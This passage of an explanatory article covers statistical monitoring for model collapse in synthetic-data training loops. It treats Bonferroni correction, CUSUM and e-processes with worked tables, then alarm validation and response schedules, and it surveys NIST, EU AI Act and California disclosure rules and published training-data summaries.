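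The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among all the tests. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.042%, and its threshold rises from 1.645 to 3.34 standard deviations. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but a decline must reach 4.2 standard deviations, instead of 2.5, before one test has an 80% chance of detecting it. Early degradation is small, so this correction can remove most of the lead time.

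Metrics computed on the same outputs are usually correlated. If all ten always moved together, they would amount to only 12 tests, and the chance of a false alarm without correction would be 46%. The Bonferroni correction still works for correlated metrics, but it is stricter than necessary. It is often better to choose one primary metric in advance and use the other nine only to investigate its alarms. The 5% is then divided among only 12 tests, which lowers the smallest detectable decline to 3.5 standard deviations.

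Another option is to act only after two alarms in a row. For one metric with independent errors, this reduces the chance of a false alarm over 12 checkpoints from 46% to 2.6%. It also delays every true alarm by at least one generation.

### Adding up small declines with CUSUM

Rare content often disappears gradually, so a rule that tests each result separately leaves out most of the evidence. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up small declines over time. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

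The developer first converts each measurement to *x*<sub>t</sub>, the number of standard deviations by which generation *t* is worse than the baseline. The running total starts at *S*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and follows the rule

*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *x*<sub>t</sub> − *k*).

The alarm goes off when *S*<sub>t</sub> exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k*, usually set to half the decline that the developer wants to detect, makes the total tend to fall while the model is healthy. Because the total can't go below zero, a long healthy period can't push it so low that a later alarm is delayed.

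Suppose a developer looks for 1,000 rare names in 10,000 outputs from each generation. In repeated runs on unchanged data, the developer finds 632 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The table uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4. Its last column is for a different test, explained below.

| Generation | Names found | *x* | CUSUM total *S* | E-process *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
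| 2 | 614 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 628 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 606 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 610 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 600 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 604 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 602 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 36.6 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at generation 8, although no single result is bad enough to fail even an uncorrected 5% test.

With these settings and independent, normally distributed errors, a healthy model sets off a false alarm once every 336 checks on average. The chance of one within 12 checks is below 4%. The next table compares CUSUM with a rule that tests each result separately and has the same average time between false alarms.

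| Lasting decline | Average checks until alarm, separate results | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 336 | 336 |
| 1 standard deviation | 25 | 8.4 |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.7 | 2.2 |

CUSUM detects small, lasting declines much faster and large ones slightly more slowly. A developer who also worries about sudden faults, such as repeated random seeds, can run both rules and set each a little stricter.

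CUSUM also adds up any error in the baseline. An average of five runs typically misses the true mean by about 0.45 standard deviations. If the baseline is too favourable by that much, false alarms come every 32 checks instead of every 336. The problem is worse for a large model trained only once. If the first model scored one standard deviation above its true average, healthy successors would seem to show a lasting decline, and the alarm would typically go off after about eight checks.

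Errors that persist between generations cause a similar problem. When each model continues from its predecessor's weights, an unlucky result in one generation may carry over to the next, so CUSUM counts it twice. In that case, each repeated baseline run should be a whole sequence of generations trained on clean data.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if a healthy loop runs long enough. An e-process can guarantee a limit on the chance of ever raising one.

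An e-process is a score that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the developer chooses to stop. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on degradation at fair odds. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 dollars. An alarm that goes off when the score reaches 20 therefore has a lifetime false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even if the developer checks daily or extends the experiment because the latest result looks suspicious.

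For normally distributed measurements, one such score follows the rule

*E*<sub>t</sub> = *E*<sub>t−1</sub> exp(δ*x*<sub>t</sub> − δ²/2),

where δ is the decline that the developer wants to detect, in standard deviations. If the model is healthy, the expected value of the exponential factor is exactly 1. With δ = 1, each generation multiplies the score by exp(*x*<sub>t</sub> − 0.5). The last column of the table of names shows the result, which passes 20 at generation 8, when CUSUM also goes off.

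After a long healthy period, the test based on *E* detects a decline more slowly than CUSUM. The logarithm of *E* falls by 0.5 per healthy generation on average, so after 20 of them a typical score is e<sup>−10</sup>. If a decline of one standard deviation then begins, the score takes about 26 generations to reach 20, while CUSUM would take about eight generations to raise an alarm.

One solution is to start a new e-process at every generation and divide the initial dollar among them. If the e-process started at generation *j* gets a share of 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)), the shares never add up to more than 1, so the total is still an e-process. The one started at generation 21 gets 1/462 of a dollar and must multiply it by 9,240 to reach 20 dollars, which takes about 18 generations at the same rate of decline. This is still slow, and CUSUM is usually more practical for a loop with a planned end.

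E-processes can also combine metrics. The average of ten e-processes is itself an e-process, however strongly the metrics overlap, as long as the developer updates them together. A single alarm on the average therefore keeps the 5% guarantee for all ten metrics. If only one metric responds, its e-process has to reach 200 instead of 20, which takes four or five more generations when the decline is one standard deviation.

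The guarantee holds even with frequent checking, but not if the baseline average is too favourable, because *x* is then positive on average for a healthy model and the gambler's odds are no longer fair.

### Testing the alarm on loops with known contamination

An alarm also has to respond to real degradation, and statistical theory can't establish that it will. The best test is to run many training loops in which the developer controls the share of synthetic data, including some that use only clean data.

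1. The developer defines degradation before looking at any results, for example as a 5% fall in accuracy on a fixed set of rare facts.
2. One group of loops sets the metric, the baseline and the threshold, which then stay fixed.
3. A new group tests the alarm. It should include model families and kinds of text that were absent from the first group, because an alarm can fit the peculiarities of one model.
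4. The results cover every loop in the new group, including those where the alarm failed.

The published forecasts by Zhang, Du and Luhan followed the same principle of fixing predictions before running the test loops.

Leaving out failures can make the lead time look longer than it is. Suppose 20 loops degrade. The alarm comes four generations early in seven of them and two generations early in another seven, but it comes late or never in the other six. The median lead time is three generations among the successes and two among all the loops, if each failure counts as zero. A developer should also report the share of failures, here 30%.

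Small tests support only weak conclusions. Zhang's entropy alarm succeeded in all five of its tests on children's stories, which shows with 95% confidence only that its detection rate is above 55% for loops of that kind. At the same confidence level, showing that the detection rate is above 90% would take 29 loops without a miss, and showing that the false-alarm rate is below 5% would take 59 healthy loops without a false alarm. Running that many loops is practical with small models, but the results may not hold for large ones.

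The alarm should also outperform a simple baseline, such as a record of the data mix, which would have matched Zhang's alarm. Varying when and how fast the synthetic share rises makes this comparison possible.

A developer can partly test a monitor at full scale without running a feedback loop. The developer can remove half of the training documents that mention certain rare names, train the next model as usual and check whether the monitor responds. This tests whether the monitor detects a known loss, although a feedback loop may remove content in a different pattern.

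### What to do when the alarm goes off

Some alarms will be false, so the first response should be the least expensive one. Suppose one generation in ten has degraded, and the alarm has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Then 64% of alarms would be correct, which is enough to justify an investigation but perhaps not enough to discard an expensive model.

A developer using the settings above might agree on a schedule like this:

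| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| CUSUM total above 2 | Measure the same model again with new outputs, and check the prompts, seeds and software |
| Total above 4 | Keep the model's outputs out of the next training set while investigating the data mix and sampling settings |
| A separate list of rare items confirms the loss | Add real data and retrain |
| Retraining doesn't restore the lost content | Return to an earlier checkpoint and its dataset |

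Repeating a measurement reduces only some kinds of error. In the example with 1,000 names, random sampling of outputs contributes a standard deviation of about 15 names, and differences between training runs contribute about 13. Drawing more outputs reduces only the first. Averaging the old and new results is also better than requiring both to fail. For two independent results and a 5% test, that requirement lowers the chance of detecting a decline of two standard deviations from 64% to 41%.

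Adding real data early can take fewer resources than adding it later, as Zhang's repair experiments suggest, but the developer must already have set that data aside. If the developer has already trained on the archived data, adding it again may restore less than fresh text would.

The right checkpoint to return to is usually earlier than the last one before the alarm. A common estimate of when a decline began is the generation after the CUSUM total was last at zero. In the table of names, the total was last at zero in generation 1, so the decline probably began at generation 2, and returning to generation 7 would keep most of the damage. This estimate is rough, but is a good reason to keep older checkpoints and the datasets that produced them.

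### A sample assurance claim

"We monitor for model collapse" is too vague for anyone to check. A useful claim would state which loss the monitor can detect, how large it must be, how likely detection is and what has to be true for that probability to hold. For the list of names, it could read:

If at least a fifth of the names on list A disappear from the model's outputs, the monitor has at least a 95% chance of raising an alarm within three generations. If nothing changes, the chance of a false alarm over 12 generations is below 4%. These probabilities depend on four assumptions. The first is that each generation supplies 10,000 independent outputs, with the same prompts and sampling settings. The second is that list A is a random sample of names that each appear in about 1 in 10,000 of a healthy model's outputs. The third is that the loss happens within one generation and lasts, and that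 the surviving names become more common by the same total amount. The fourth and weakest is that a healthy full-size model produces 632 of the names on average, with independent, normally distributed variation and a standard deviation of 20. These last figures come from repeated runs of a smaller model.

The 95% follows from the earlier calculations. If 200 names disappear and the other 800 become 25% more common, the expected number of names found falls from 632 to 571, or about 3.1 standard deviations. The CUSUM total then has about a 98% chance of passing 4 within three generations. If the surviving names didn't become more common, the count would fall further, making the loss easier to detect. A gradual loss would take longer to detect.

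The fourth premise is the weakest because the developer can't check it without training the full-size model many times. If the true standard deviation is 40, false alarms occur about once every 18 generations instead of once every 336. If the true average is 612, a healthy model will typically set off the alarm after about eight generations.

Even if every premise is true, the claim covers only names of about that frequency. A model could lose rare facts, unusual grammar or much rarer names without setting off the alarm. Covering other kinds of content would require similar claims for each, with the false-alarm rate divided among the claims.

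### What official rules require

The most direct official guidance on model collapse is in the generative AI profile (AI 600-1) of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The profile describes model collapse as data points disappearing from a new model's outputs when training relies too heavily on synthetic data.

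In its profile of the *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST suggests that developers assess the proportion of synthetic training data and verify that the data isn't too uniform or too heavily machine-generated. It also recommends checking for duplicates, particularly in synthetic data, and estimating the bias and statistical variance of every metric used before release. Estimating variance is the same task as measuring a baseline. However, the profile doesn't set a maximum synthetic share, name a metric for lost content or say how often to test. A developer could follow the suggestion about proportions by making a single estimate and learn little about early collapse. The framework is under revision, according to its web page.

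The European Union's AI Act has a binding rule on feedback loops, but it covers fewer systems. Article 15(4) applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the example of a recruitment tool that learns only from the candidates it selected, and so gets no data on whether the people it rejected would have done well.

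This rule does not yet apply. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before these dates come under the rule only if their design later changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

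If a company replaces its language model each year with a newly trained one, the model may fall outside Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, because each version stops learning before release. The article also refers to biased outputs, not lost content, though the loss of a minority dialect could count as both. Technical standards will have to settle much of this. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the legal terms with machine-learning research, partly to help the people writing those standards and developing measurement methods.

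A separate EU rule, Article 53(1)(d), already requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In its section on synthetic data, developers must state whether they used such data, of which types, and which models generated it. Fines for non-compliance can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

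The form doesn't require developers to report what share of their training data is synthetic. The European Commission says they need not disclose the exact mix of their sources, and they report the total size of the text data as one of three bands, the highest being anything over 10 trillion tokens. The section on synthetic data covers only data that the developer generated or commissioned. Machine-written pages collected from the web belong under web data, where developers don't have to report how much of the text is machine-written.

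Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, the summary must state whether the developer used synthetic data generation, and the developer can answer with a yes or no.

### What developers disclose

Developers were slow to publish the EU summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The paper grades four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, which the company had not labelled as an EU summary.

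Three of the five documents got full marks for transparency in the section covering synthetic and other data. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 got 60%, largely because it omitted one field and put that field's information in another, and Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 9%. These scores measure how well a developer completed the form, so a developer can get full marks without disclosing how much synthetic data it used.

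The EU's AI Office could enforce the rule from August 2026, and by the end of that month it had sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. Maynard, who collected the published summaries for a personal website, points out that there is no central register, so finding them takes some effort.

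The large developers confirm in their training data summaries that they train on synthetic data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists synthetic text as one of the types.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, alongside specialised internal and third-party models. GPT-6 Astra is therefore part of a feedback loop, though that alone doesn't show harm.

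Some of this synthetic data covers subjects, languages and tasks where specialised training data is scarce. It may well improve the model there, but the developer has the least human text in these areas for checking what the model has lost. OpenAI also collected web data until May 2026, by which time a substantial share of new pages was machine-written.

The summary doesn't give the synthetic share of the training data or any results from monitoring for collapse. A total of "more than 10 trillion tokens" could be 1% synthetic or 60%. OpenAI may well track both internally, but outside evaluators don't have the repeated training runs they would need to estimate ordinary variation between runs.
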